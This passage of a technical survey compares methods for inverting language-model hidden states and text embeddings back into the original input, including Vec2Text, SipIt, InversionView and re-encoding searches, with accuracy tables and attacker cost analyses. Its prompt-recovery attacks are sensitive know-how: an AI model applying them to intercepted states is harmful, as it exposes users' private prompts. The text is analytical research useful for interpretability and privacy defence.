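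The score combines three measures: a language model's answer to a question about the text's main point, its answer to a question about a detail, and the overlap in proper nouns and numbers between the candidate and the original. The model answers using only the candidate, and the same model judges the answers. The final evaluation uses the same kinds of question on unseen texts and averages the scores for main points and details. In the table, an output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats. All hidden states come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

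| Decoder | Training | Overall score | Repetitive outputs | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Teacher forcing | 0.458 | 0.6% | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One DPO round | 0.511 | 16.3% | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four DPO rounds | 0.608 | 28.4% | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B | Teacher forcing | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B | One DPO round | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B | Four DPO rounds | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 |

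The gains are large, but repetition also increased sharply. Longer outputs are also more likely to include the answer to a question. The same model provided the training scores and judged the test answers, so the inverter may have learned to produce text that this particular model scores highly. These results don't show an improvement in token accuracy or exact match, and a repetitive text could score well on the questions while being a worse copy of the original.

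Longer or more repetitive text does not fully explain the improvement. When a Qwen3-4B decoder read states from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, one round of DPO raised the score from 0.411 to 0.503. The average length rose only from 28 to 30 words, and the share of repetitive outputs from 0.5% to 2%.

It is less clear that the gain comes from correcting the mismatch between training and use. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone, which helped only marginally even though it too trained the decoder on prefixes written by the inverter. Most of the gain seems to have come from the comparison with rejected texts, which probably taught the inverter which content raises the score. Testing whether DPO reduces the spread of errors would require measuring accuracy after correct and incorrect prefixes, before and after the DPO rounds.

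## Objectives other than naming the original token

Most inverters so far learn to give the original token a high probability. An inverter can instead learn to predict the token's embedding, and a lookup then finds the token with the nearest embedding. Attackers can use this method to recover a prompt. An inverter can also learn to generate many texts for which the target model produces nearly the same vector. This suits interpretability researchers, who want to know which features of a text the vector depends on.

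### Predicting the embedding

Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, built an early inverter of this kind, Embed Parrot. They started with two methods that need no training. One applies the target model's own output layer to each hidden state and takes the top-scoring token. The other compares the state with every embedding in the vocabulary and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity,

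cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It ignores a vector's overall length, but a few very large entries can still dominate the direction of a hidden state and so the result.

The table gives F1 for both methods on Llama-2-7B and on ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese–English model with 28 layers.

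| Layer | Llama-2, output layer | Llama-2, nearest embedding | ChatGLM, output layer | ChatGLM, nearest embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 85 | 71 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 73 | 69 | 96 |
| 10 | 2 | 65 | 67 | 94 |
| 15 | 3 | 62 | 74 | 91 |
| 20 | 13 | 54 | 65 | 61 |
| 25 | 18 | 39 | 49 | 52 |
| 30 | 20 | 26 | – | – |
| Last | 23 | 17 | 39 | 40 |

The nearest-embedding method gets worse as later layers add other information to the token's embedding. The output layer's rising scores on Llama-2 probably come from predictions of the next token, as in the test on Phi-3.5. A correctly predicted next token also appears in the text, so F1 counts it as a match even though it is in the wrong position.

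Embed Parrot tries to undo what the layers added. For Llama-2, it works in four steps:

1. A linear input adapter maps each 4,096-entry state to the 1,600 entries that GPT-2 XL accepts.
2. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, processes these vectors and outputs one vector per position.
3. A linear output adapter maps each output back to 4,096 entries, which gives a predicted embedding yᵢ.
4. The nearest-embedding lookup turns yᵢ into a token.

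GPT-2 XL normally writes text left to right, but here it never receives a recovered word, so Embed Parrot is a contextual labeller that outputs vectors instead of vocabulary scores. Training raises the cosine similarity between yᵢ and the true token's embedding, e(tᵢ). In its usual form, the loss for one position is

1 − cos(yᵢ, e(tᵢ)).

Wan and colleagues trained Embed Parrot on financial texts, for only one late layer of each model. On a separate set of financial questions, its F1 score was 62 at layer 30 of Llama-2, compared with 26 for the nearest-embedding method. At ChatGLM's last layer, the scores were 70 and 40. Wan and colleagues expected better results at earlier layers but left that for future work. They also added a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which slightly lowered most scores.

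Two of the paper's tables list the same Embed Parrot scores under different metric names, so these figures are somewhat uncertain. The F1 scores above follow the labelling that fits the paper's other results. The other labelling would give 66 and 75. The Llama-2 baseline scored 85 on F1 and only 65 on ROUGE-1 at layer 0, which in the paper's notation is the embedding itself. The lookup should be perfect there, because every embedding is its own nearest neighbour. Some of Embed Parrot's apparent errors may therefore come from converting tokens to text or from the scoring.

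On Wikipedia text, the Llama-2 versions with the added penalty averaged a ROUGE-1 of about 66, but they scored almost 99 on texts of fewer than eight tokens and between 46 and 50 on longer ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had memorized the short texts. A simpler explanation is that many lines in this dataset are blank or contain only a heading.

### A close vector and the wrong word

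Cosine loss measures how far the prediction is from the true embedding, but the lookup depends on whether another embedding is closer. Suppose that embeddings have only two entries, that the true token is "correspondent" at (1, 0), and that "journalist" lies nearby at (0.96, 0.28). An inverter could make either of these predictions:

| Prediction | Similarity to "correspondent" | Similarity to "journalist" | Word chosen | Cosine loss |
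|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.20) | 0.980 | 0.997 | journalist | 0.02 |
| (0.98, −0.20) | 0.980 | 0.885 | correspondent | 0.02 |

Both predictions are equally far from the true embedding, so they have the same loss, but the first selects the wrong word. The lookup is certain to be right only if the angle between the prediction and the true embedding is less than half the angle between the true embedding and its nearest neighbour. Here the two words are about 16 degrees apart, so the limit is about 8 degrees, and the predictions are off by about 12. A prediction can therefore be very similar to the true embedding and still select the wrong word when other embeddings are close by.

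Cross-entropy compares the words with one another. In this example, it uses each similarity multiplied by 20 as a vocabulary score and converts the scores to probabilities. The first prediction gives "correspondent" a probability of 0.42, for a loss of 0.87, and the second gives it a probability of 0.87, for a loss of 0.14. Training on the first prediction would raise the score of "correspondent" and lower that of "journalist", whereas cosine loss has no term for "journalist".

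Cosine loss has another weakness when the hidden states make two words equally likely and rule out the rest. The prediction with the highest expected cosine similarity points midway between the two words' embeddings, and the word nearest to that direction may be a third one. A classifier would give each of the two words a probability of 0.5 and output one of them.

Wan and colleagues report the kind of errors this account predicts, such as "People" being decoded as "Person". On the longest financial texts (256 to 511 tokens), Llama-2's F1 fell to 51 while a semantic similarity score rose to 79.

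The paper gives no results for the same network trained with cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much the cosine loss reduces accuracy. The single-state classifier of Luo, Yu and Xiao recovered over 90% of tokens from last-layer states with a much smaller network, but on other models and texts. Predicting embeddings may have an advantage, because the output can land near a rare token that never occurred in training. An inverter trained with cross-entropy could keep this advantage by computing its vocabulary scores from the similarities, as in the example.

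### Sampling texts that give nearly the same vector

*InversionView*, whose decoder Huang and colleagues connected to a vector through its own attention layers, aims to find the information in the vector, which it treats as whatever is common to all texts that produce nearly the same vector. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give almost the same vector, and sentences about other people do not, the vector mainly encodes that the subject is John.

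Write f(x) for the vector that a text x produces at the chosen place in the target model, and z for the vector under study. The set of interest is

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where D is a distance and ε a threshold chosen by the researcher. In their three main studies, Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1. For D, they used either 1 − cos(f(x), z) or the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of z.

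Different texts rarely produce exactly the same vector (the injectivity theorem implies this for complete last-token states), so if ε were zero, the set would usually contain only the original text. A positive ε leaves out details that barely change the vector.

Enumerating every possible text is usually infeasible, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder with the ordinary autoregressive loss to reconstruct the original text from its vector. They then draw many samples from the decoder instead of taking the most probable text. Ordinary sampling stays too close to the original to cover the set, so they increase variety in two ways. First, they raise the temperature T, which divides the decoder's scores before they become probabilities. Raising T from 1 to 2, for example, changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33. Second, they add random noise to the vector before decoding.

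Huang and colleagues then run each sample back through the target model, compute D at every position, and keep the smallest value. They sort the samples by whether that value falls within the threshold. A researcher compares the two groups to find features common to the texts inside the threshold but missing from the rest.

This check guarantees that every text in the inside group belongs there, but not that the group is representative. If the decoder wrote only sentences about John's holidays, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the vector encodes holidays. Training discourages such gaps, because the decoder has a high loss on texts it never writes. Huang and colleagues also tested coverage in one study by enumerating the possible inputs. In addition, they wrote counterexamples to their own conclusions, and all of these fell outside the threshold.

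### Counting letters

One target model is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Its input looks like "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", and the correct next token is 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. The model was right on 99.5% of test inputs.

Huang and colleagues followed an input in which "g" occurred three times. They first took the vector at the "g" after the bar, just after the first layer's attention. All the samples inside the threshold had "g" as the letter to count, but some had four. After the same layer's feed-forward network, only samples with three remained inside, so this network had made the count much more distinct. In the second layer, attention copies information from the letter to the colon. Samples for the vector it adds there still had a count of three, which the model needs for the answer, but the letter could be "c" or "m", so information about the letter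 had largely been lost.

They tested this account by replacing the attention outputs at the letter and the colon with those from an input that differed in one character. Replacing either output on the proposed path accounted for the whole change in the model's answer, as expected if the count travels along that path.

The method can also explain a model's mistakes. In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, samples showed that the vectors used to predict the first digit of the answer did not consistently include a carry from the ones column. In 247 + 355, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so a carry from the ones column changes the first digit from 5 to 6. Huang and colleagues found that this missing information accounted for all of the model's errors, which occurred on about 2% of test sums.

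### Why exact match is the wrong score

In the letter-counting model, a text with three "m"s is a correct sample for the hidden state at the colon, and it shows that the letter no longer matters there. Exact match would count this sample as an error. A decoder that always returned the original text would score 100% on exact match but be useless, since the researcher usually has that text already.

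A better evaluation would measure what share of the samples fall inside the threshold and how well they cover the set. Both measures are necessary because a decoder that only repeats the original would have every sample inside the threshold but cover little of the set.

Exact match can also reward recovering details that the target model doesn't use. In the addition model, the closest samples for one vector at the plus sign reproduced the first two digits of the original number, 982. But the vectors at that position were nearly identical for all inputs, with a maximum distance of 0.018, and replacing the vector with the average across inputs had almost no effect on the model's answers. A precise inverter could recover digits from this vector, but under the threshold of 0.1 they correctly count as unimportant.

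The conclusion depends on the threshold ε. For 550 + 737, a very small ε leaves only sums whose two numbers start with 5 and 7, in that order. A larger ε also allows the reverse order, and a still larger one requires only that one of the numbers start with 5. Huang and colleagues regard these as the same information at different levels of detail, but a researcher still has to decide which level matters.

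### Noise during training and a score for features

*InversionView* relies on visual inspection of samples. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace this with a numerical test and change how the decoder learns. Instead of a set with a sharp edge, they define a probability for each text,

P(x; z) ∝ k(D(f(x), z) / ε),

where k falls as the distance grows. With k(d) = exp(−d²), a text at half of ε has a weight of 0.78 and one at twice ε has 0.02. A sharp cut-off at ε gives *InversionView*'s set again.

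Luo, Zhou and Dong train a generator for this distribution by adding noise, matched to k, to each stored vector while keeping the original text as the label. Each text then belongs to a small region instead of a single point. Where the regions of several texts overlap, the generator must spread its probability over all of them. Without noise, the generator tended to memorize which text belonged to which vector. *InversionView* adds noise only when sampling.

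They also connect the vector to the decoder differently. They first fine-tune GPT-2 Small on texts from the task, then freeze it and train extra control layers. If q is the query at the decoder's current position, and k_z and v_z are a key and a value computed from the vector, each head adds

tanh(q · k_z) · v_z

to the decoder's state. The factor tanh(q · k_z) can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The vector therefore doesn't compete with the written words for attention, and the decoder can ignore it without needing a blank vector.

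The numerical test is the feature consistency rate, the share of sampled texts that have the same value of some feature as the original. Suppose that all ten samples for the colon in the letter-counting model match the original's count of three, but only two match its letter, "g". The rate is then 100% for the count and 20% for the letter. Each rate should be compared with chance, which is about 11% for a count equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9.

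Luo, Zhou and Dong compared their generator with *InversionView* on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Across the model's 144 attention heads, the average share of samples outside the threshold fell from 10.2% with *InversionView* to 3.5% with their generator. For the worst head, it fell from 60.5% to 31.7%.

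This saves sampling time, but it doesn't show better coverage, since samples that stay closer to the original are also less likely to fall outside. The gain may not come from the control layers alone, because GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and was already trained on ordinary text, while Huang and colleagues used a two-layer decoder for this task.

The feature test gives stronger evidence that the samples are informative. The five heads with the highest rate for the name to be predicted were all ones that earlier research had linked to copying or suppressing that name. On translation prompts in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the test showed that attention outputs carry the task (such as English to French) from about layer 13 and the word to translate from about layer 16.

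The 2025 version of *InverseScope* worked on target models of up to 7 billion parameters but was reliable only for inputs of tens of tokens. A later version, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, reports results on models of up to 14 billion parameters and on inputs unlike those in training.

### Rewarding the match directly

Both methods still train the decoder to write the original text and rely on variation to reach its neighbours. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, add a stage that drops the original text from the objective. Their generator starts as a copy of the target model, Qwen3.6-27B, and first trains with teacher forcing on 8 million pairs of vectors and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for any text x that gives a high value of

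s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where v is the supplied vector and hₜ(x) is the target model's layer-42 state at position t of the new text. Training computes the reward over the last 16 tokens and subtracts a small penalty for length. Because this stage needs no original text, v can be any direction, including one that a researcher constructed and no text ever produced.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on 486 hidden states from unseen web text. They subtracted the average state from all vectors before comparing them, because hidden states share a large common part that would make unrelated texts look similar.

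| Source of the text | Selection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | Average single sample | 0.76 |
| Trained generator | Best of 8 | 0.82 |
| Trained generator | Best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Existing web text | Best match in 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Best of 2 | 0.61 |
| Untrained copy of the target model | Best of 8 | 0.19 |

A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state in words, and a second model can reconstruct the state from them. Two of its descriptions are about as long as eight of the generator's texts. The autoencoder is at a disadvantage here because a good description of a state doesn't necessarily produce a similar state when the target model reads it.

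The generator finds close matches, but how much reinforcement learning contributed is unknown because De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare the two training stages with equal computing power. The reward also favours the single closest text and has no term for variety. In a test on directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into separate features, eight generated texts had the variety of about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight found in existing text. This lower variety makes the generator less useful for finding everything a set of texts has in common, which is the aim of *InversionView*.

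The generated texts can be informative even where they depart from the original. In one selected example, the original described a cart with a bad wheel and mentioned "aisle six" but never said where the scene took place. The generated text placed it in a "grocery store". Across 102 passages that implied a concept without stating it, at least one of eight generated texts named the concept 28% of the time, compared with 9% for existing text and 48% for the natural-language autoencoder.

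The word "store" may come from the hidden state, but the generator could also have inferred it from "cart" and "aisle". Running the generated text through the target model with and without "grocery store" would help distinguish these explanations. If removing the words hardly changed the similarity, the match would be poor evidence that the state encodes a store.

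## Searching and checking candidates during decoding

Re-encoding, or running a candidate text back through the target model, can help recover text as well as interpret a state. It lets an inverter choose between candidates without relying on its own probabilities, but it requires access to the target model for every candidate checked. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search use only the inverter's probabilities, so they don't need the target model after training.

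### What beam search can and cannot repair

Suppose that the true text is "in the spirit" and that the decoder gives three candidate texts these probabilities:

| Text | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the table | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| in the spirit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| in the letter | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding starts with "on" and ends with "on the table". A beam of width two keeps both "on" and "in", then both "on the" (0.45) and "in the" (0.36). The third token reverses their ranking, and the search returns "in the spirit". The search recovers the true text because the decoder assigns it the highest probability as a complete sequence.

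If the true text is "in the letter", beam search fails at any width, because even an exhaustive search would return "in the spirit". A narrow beam can also drop a good text too early. If the true text began with "at", which has a probability of 0.1, a beam of width two would drop it after the first step, but a wider beam might keep it.

Re-encoding can identify "in the letter" as the correct text despite its low probability. When the target model processes "in the letter", the third hidden state matches the observed one up to rounding error, while the third state for "in the spirit" does not. But re-encoding can only test the candidates it is given, so a separate step has to propose the correct text.

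### Beam search over a short list

Luo and colleagues use beam search in an attack designed for an adversary who can make few queries and has no example texts. The attacker sends every vocabulary item through the target model in random order and keeps the resulting states as labelled examples. For GPT-2, this takes as few as 50,257 tokens, one for each vocabulary item.

The attacker then compares each intercepted state with the examples and finds the nearest tokens. It converts the distances to the nearest few into probabilities p₁, …, pₖ and computes their entropy,

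−p₁ log p₁ − … − pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts the nearest token only if the entropy is below 0.05. With two candidates and natural logarithms, this means a probability of about 99% for the leading one.

The attacker adds the accepted states to the examples and trains a six-layer classifier on all of them. The classifier labels more states under the same entropy limit. The attacker adds these to the examples too and can repeat the training. Beam search with a width of six then fills the remaining gaps. For each gap, it tries only the five tokens nearest to the state and scores them with a separate language model, such as GPT-2.

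The table shows why a short list is useful. It gives nearest-neighbour results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with one example per token. In the paper, a layer number refers to the states entering that layer.

| Layer | Nearest token is right | Right token among nearest 5 | Right token among nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 45% | 57% | 59% |
| 20 | 29% | 40% | 44% |
| 30 | 11% | 18% | 21% |

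A language model choosing from the whole vocabulary would often pick a plausible but wrong word. The five-candidate list excludes nearly all of these words, and the language model can then filter out candidates that don't fit the sentence. But according to the table, even a perfect choice from the five would add only 7 to 12 points to the nearest-neighbour accuracy, and at layer 30 the list lacks the right token 82% of the time. Extending the list to ten helps little.

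Luo and colleagues measured each stage's contribution with eight examples per token. These are token accuracies for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text:

| Layer | Nearest neighbour | With classifier | With classifier and beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 60.9% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| 29 | 24.6% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| Output layer | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20.3% |

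Beam search helps most at layer 29, where it adds about 7 points, and nearly as much on the two other datasets. The classifier adds 27 points at the same layer. The 7 points may overstate the benefit of search, because if the version without beam search leaves uncertain tokens blank, some of the gain comes from simply making a guess. Filling each blank with the nearest token would have been a useful comparison.

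The search also doesn't use the distances within the list of five, so a very close token has no advantage over a distant one. It doesn't score the words that earlier stages have already labelled either, so in "It is […] the spirit", the known words "the spirit" have no effect on the choice between "in" and "on". Adding the known words' log-probabilities to the score would fix this second problem.

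One test question was about when "the word 'Slavs'" appeared in Yugoslavia's national anthem. At layer 20, with one example per token, beam search filled the gap for "word" with "statement", which fits the grammar. From the final states, it filled most of the question with repetitions of "T" and "riter", presumably because few of the lists contained the right token. Using more examples per token helps more than search does. For Phi-3.5 at layer 18, increasing the number from one to 16 raised the complete attack's accuracy from 40% to 60%.

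### Correcting a text repeatedly

Vec2Text, from 2023, is the best-known inverter to use re-encoding. The sentence embeddings it inverts usually come from models trained to place related texts close together. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes its correction loop:

1. A T5-based inverter writes a first guess from the target embedding e.
2. The embedding model computes the guess's embedding, ê.
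3. A second T5-based network, the corrector, receives e, ê, their difference e − ê and the guess itself, and writes a new text.
4. The new text becomes the guess, and the loop returns to step 2.

A separate small network expands each of the three vectors into 16 pseudo-tokens, so the corrector's encoder reads 80 vectors for a 32-token guess. The corrector trains on first guesses paired with the true texts, using the ordinary token loss. The loop queries the embedding model but does not need its weights or gradients.

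The loop can also keep a beam of b complete texts. The corrector writes b new versions of each, and re-encoding selects the b texts, out of up to b², whose embeddings are closest to e. With b = 4, 50 rounds would take up to about 800 queries. The following results are for 32-token Wikipedia passages:

| Decoding | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 67 | 0% |
| Beam search without correction | 34.5 | 67 | 1% |
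| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with a beam of texts | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% |

The beam search in the second row already includes a re-encoding check: it proposes several texts and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the target. Together, the search and check add less than 3 BLEU points, probably because the list rarely contains a text much better than the first guess. Correction adds far more because each round uses the remaining error to write new candidates. Part of the gain from the first correction may come from having a second trained network, but the next 49 rounds raise BLEU from 51 to 85 with that same network.

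Exact match barely changes between 20 and 50 corrections. With greedy decoding, the loop can get stuck, because a corrector that returns its guess unchanged will receive the same input in the next round and return it again. Keeping several texts gives the corrector other candidates to work on, which may explain why exact match rises from 41% to 92%. The gain is smaller for longer text. For passages averaging 81 tokens, with embeddings from an OpenAI model, exact match was 3.4% without a beam of texts and 8% with one.

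Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results with minor discrepancies and confirmed that accuracy depends strongly on text length. They used the original trained weights, so they tested the decoding but not whether a new training run would work as well. They also did not have the OpenAI inverter for 32-token texts, because its weights were never public. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models and stops the loop when the similarity stops improving.

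These figures may not carry over to a language model's hidden states. Sentence embeddings are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the difference between two embeddings probably gives the corrector a useful hint about what to change. A last-token state is not trained this way. A full set of per-token hidden states gives better feedback than either, because a mismatch at position 3 points to an error in one of the first three tokens.

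### Testing one token at a time

With causal attention, an attacker can check candidates after every token instead of waiting for a complete text. Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt algorithm tests vocabulary items at each position until one produces a hidden state that matches the observed one within a small tolerance.

For 20 tokens in GPT-2, testing the whole vocabulary at every position would take about a million tests, and trying candidates in random order takes half that on average. SipIt shortens the search by using gradients to choose which candidates to try. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, the released code adjusts a trial vector to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, tests the nearest real token after every adjustment, and rules that token out if it fails.

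On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when candidates were tested in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on plausible wording. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tested about 270 tokens per position, or about 0.21% of the vocabulary, but took 549 seconds per prompt.

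Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of search in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. A language model ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next, and the attack tests tokens in that order by re-encoding them. It finds the right token after about 100 tests on average and takes around two minutes to recover a 50-token prompt.

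The test covered 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers of each model. For Gemma-2-2B, the attack recovered every prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all of them up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Unusual wording moves the right token down the language model's list of candidates but doesn't remove it, so the ranking mainly affects how long the search takes.

The few errors come from the tolerance. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, or in two runs on the same machine, so the attack has to accept states that nearly match. If the tolerance is too large, the attack can accept a wrong token before it reaches the right one. This happened mainly with newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". If the tolerance is too small, no token passes, and the attack has to test the whole vocabulary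 and choose the token with the closest state. A full search at every position would avoid early acceptance but take far longer.

### Searching with gradients alone

Dong and colleagues also assume access to the weights, but their searches adjust all positions at once. They start with a trial vector for each token and run these vectors through the model's first layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors, by default for 50,000 steps, to reduce the distance between the resulting states and the observed ones. The search replaces each vector with the most similar vocabulary embedding only at the end.

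Adjusting the input vectors directly recovered 53% of the short prompts exactly from layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, but only 6% from layer 8. In the deeper search, the gradients reached a magnitude of about 10¹², which makes the steps unstable. The alternative search writes each trial vector as

w = (5/π) · arctan(z · B),

where B is a fixed set of 4,096 perpendicular basis vectors and gradient descent adjusts the 4,096 weights in z. The arctan keeps every entry of w between −2.5 and 2.5. Since the basis spans the whole space, there are no fewer numbers to find than before. The benefit probably comes from steadier steps. Its exact match fell from 48% at layer 8 to 32% at layer 16, 27% at layer 24 and 4% at layer 32.

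SipIt gets perfect scores with similar access, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost in Dong and colleagues' search comes from not testing the chosen tokens. Their search can move close to the right embedding, select a neighbouring word and return it without running that word through the model. But it scales to long texts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, it reached a token F1 of 87 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens.

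*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* adds the missing test to a gradient search on GPT-2 Small. The search works position by position, adjusting one trial vector for up to K steps. It then runs the C vocabulary items closest to that vector through the model, nearest first, and keeps the first whose hidden state matches the target, or the nearest item if none matches.

On 10-token web texts, exact match rose from 66.9% with K = 1,000 steps and a range of C = 2,000 candidates to 97.5% with K = 2,000 and C = 10,000. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* attributes this gain to the wider range of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with C fixed at 2,000, raising K to 2,000 brought exact match to about 84%, so the extra steps account for over half of the gain if the samples are comparable. A range of 10,000 candidates is also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary,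 so the most accurate version is partly an exhaustive search.

Its errors fall mostly on "the", "and", "of" and commas. The embeddings of such common tokens lie close together, so a small error in the trial vector makes the wrong one the nearest match. Names, technical terms and digits are easier to recover. One-state inverters, by contrast, keep the ordinary wording and lose the names.

### Detecting failed recoveries

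Re-encoding can also show whether a recovery succeeded, even without the original text. Suppose an inverter returns "It is on the spirit" for "It is in the spirit". The first two re-encoded states match the observed ones, but the third, fourth and fifth do not.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* adds up the squared differences from left to right. The total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for texts recovered exactly, but for texts with an error it jumped at the first wrong token and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher. An attacker can therefore keep the successful recoveries and, in the others, return to the first error to test more candidates.

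The paper presents this signal as an advantage over SipIt, which checks a token at every step and stops at a match. But the same calculation works on any inverter's output, as long as someone can run it through the target model. It could also help with the sentences that Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter omits, since the first mismatch would show where a gap begins.

The ten orders of magnitude depend on clean, full-precision states. Rounding, different hardware or deliberate noise would raise the total for correct texts, so the attacker would need a looser threshold. If the attacker has only the last token's state, the check can detect an error but not locate it.

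### Access and computing cost

The accuracies above come from attackers with different access and different amounts of computing time for each text.

| Method | Needed for each new text | Work for each text | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Luo and colleagues | Hidden states | One pass through a small network per token | 94% of tokens or more (GPT-2, Wikipedia) |
| Vec2Text | Sentence embedding and queries | 50 rounds of correction | 92% exact at 32 tokens |
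| Search of Thomas and colleagues | Hidden states and the target's layers | About 100 tests per token | 99.7–100% exact at up to 50 tokens |
| SipIt | Hidden states, weights and gradients | 28 seconds per 20-token text (GPT-2) | 100% exact |
| Basis search of Dong and colleagues | Hidden states, weights and gradients | 50,000 steps by default | 4–48% exact, depending on layer |

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* compares its own method with SipIt, which has the same access, on the same 100 ten-token texts. The most accurate version of its method recovered 96% of the texts exactly at 31 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

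A trained inverter requires most of its computation during training, before it processes any intercepted text. Vec2Text's slowest training run took about two days on four GPUs. Nikolaou and colleagues note that SipIt needs no training and treat trained inverters as complementary to it, not directly comparable. An attacker recovering thousands of prompts may therefore prefer a slightly less accurate classifier, while a long search can be practical for a single valuable prompt.

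The search used by Thomas and colleagues needs no gradients, so an attacker who can observe the hidden states of their own texts could also run it with queries alone. Each test resends the text recovered so far, so at 100 tests per position, a 20-token text would take about 21,000 tokens of queries. The smallest query budget in Luo and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 would cover two such texts, whereas their labelled examples can be used to invert any number.

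The search could also take less compute if a classifier ranked the candidates instead of a language model. On Wikipedia text, the GPT-2 classifier's first choice is usually right even from the last layer, so most positions would need only one test. Re-encoding would catch most of the wrong choices before they affected the next position.

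## What the inverter is trained on

The searches in the previous section work on any text because they test their candidates on the target model. A trained inverter learns from example texts, so its accuracy also depends on how closely those examples resemble the texts it has to recover. The two can differ in subject matter, tokens and length, and a small training set can leave gaps even when its texts are of the right kind. These differences tend to occur together. For example, programming prompts differ in subject from the ordinary prose an inverter may be trained on, and they contain symbols that are rare or absent in its training data.

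### How training texts become a prior

Write x for a text and H for its hidden states. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | H) = p(H | x) · p(x) / p(H).

The prior, p(x), is the probability of the text before anyone looks at the states. The likelihood, p(H | x), is the probability of the states given the text. Since p(H) is the same for every candidate, the most probable candidate given the states is the one with the largest p(H | x) · p(x). Dong and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of training texts is crucial, because the attacker can't change the target model, on which the likelihood depends, but can change the prior by training on different texts. They conclude that the training texts should be as similar as possible to the victim's prompts.

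The inverter learns its prior over text from the training data as it learns to decode hidden states. If text x occurs in that data with probability q(x), the training loss is lowest when the probability the inverter assigns to x given hidden states H is proportional to p(H | x) · q(x).

The prior matters because a trained inverter reads the states only approximately. With a perfect inverter and exact states, the injectivity theorem implies that p(H | x) would almost surely be zero for every text except the true one, so the inverter would recover that text under any prior that gave it some probability. Suppose instead that the true text is a line of code, and that the inverter's reading of the states favours it over a similar English sentence by 5 to 1. If the sentence is 50 times as common in training, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for the sentence, which is the wrong text. If the reading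 favoured the code by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 20 to 1 for the code despite the same prior. Unsuitable training texts should therefore do most harm where the states are hard to read, for example when the inverter receives only one state or when a defender has added noise.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Dong and colleagues trained their T5 inverter on Instruction-2M, a collection of short instructions, and tested it on held-out instructions and two other sets of prompts. The last column gives the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between sentence embeddings of the true and recovered texts.

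| Test set | Average tokens | Token F1 | Exact match | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 96.87 | 61.38% | 97.9 |
| NoRobots | 89 | 65.76 | 13.00% | 83.9 |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 72.90 | 0% | 93.6 |

NoRobots contains longer prompts on general topics. Dong and colleagues conclude that the inverter performs poorly both on longer prompts and under distribution shift. Length can't be the whole explanation, because F1 was 7 points higher on SyntheticGPT, whose prompts are twice as long as those in NoRobots. The wording of SyntheticGPT's prompts may be closer to that of the training instructions, or more predictable.

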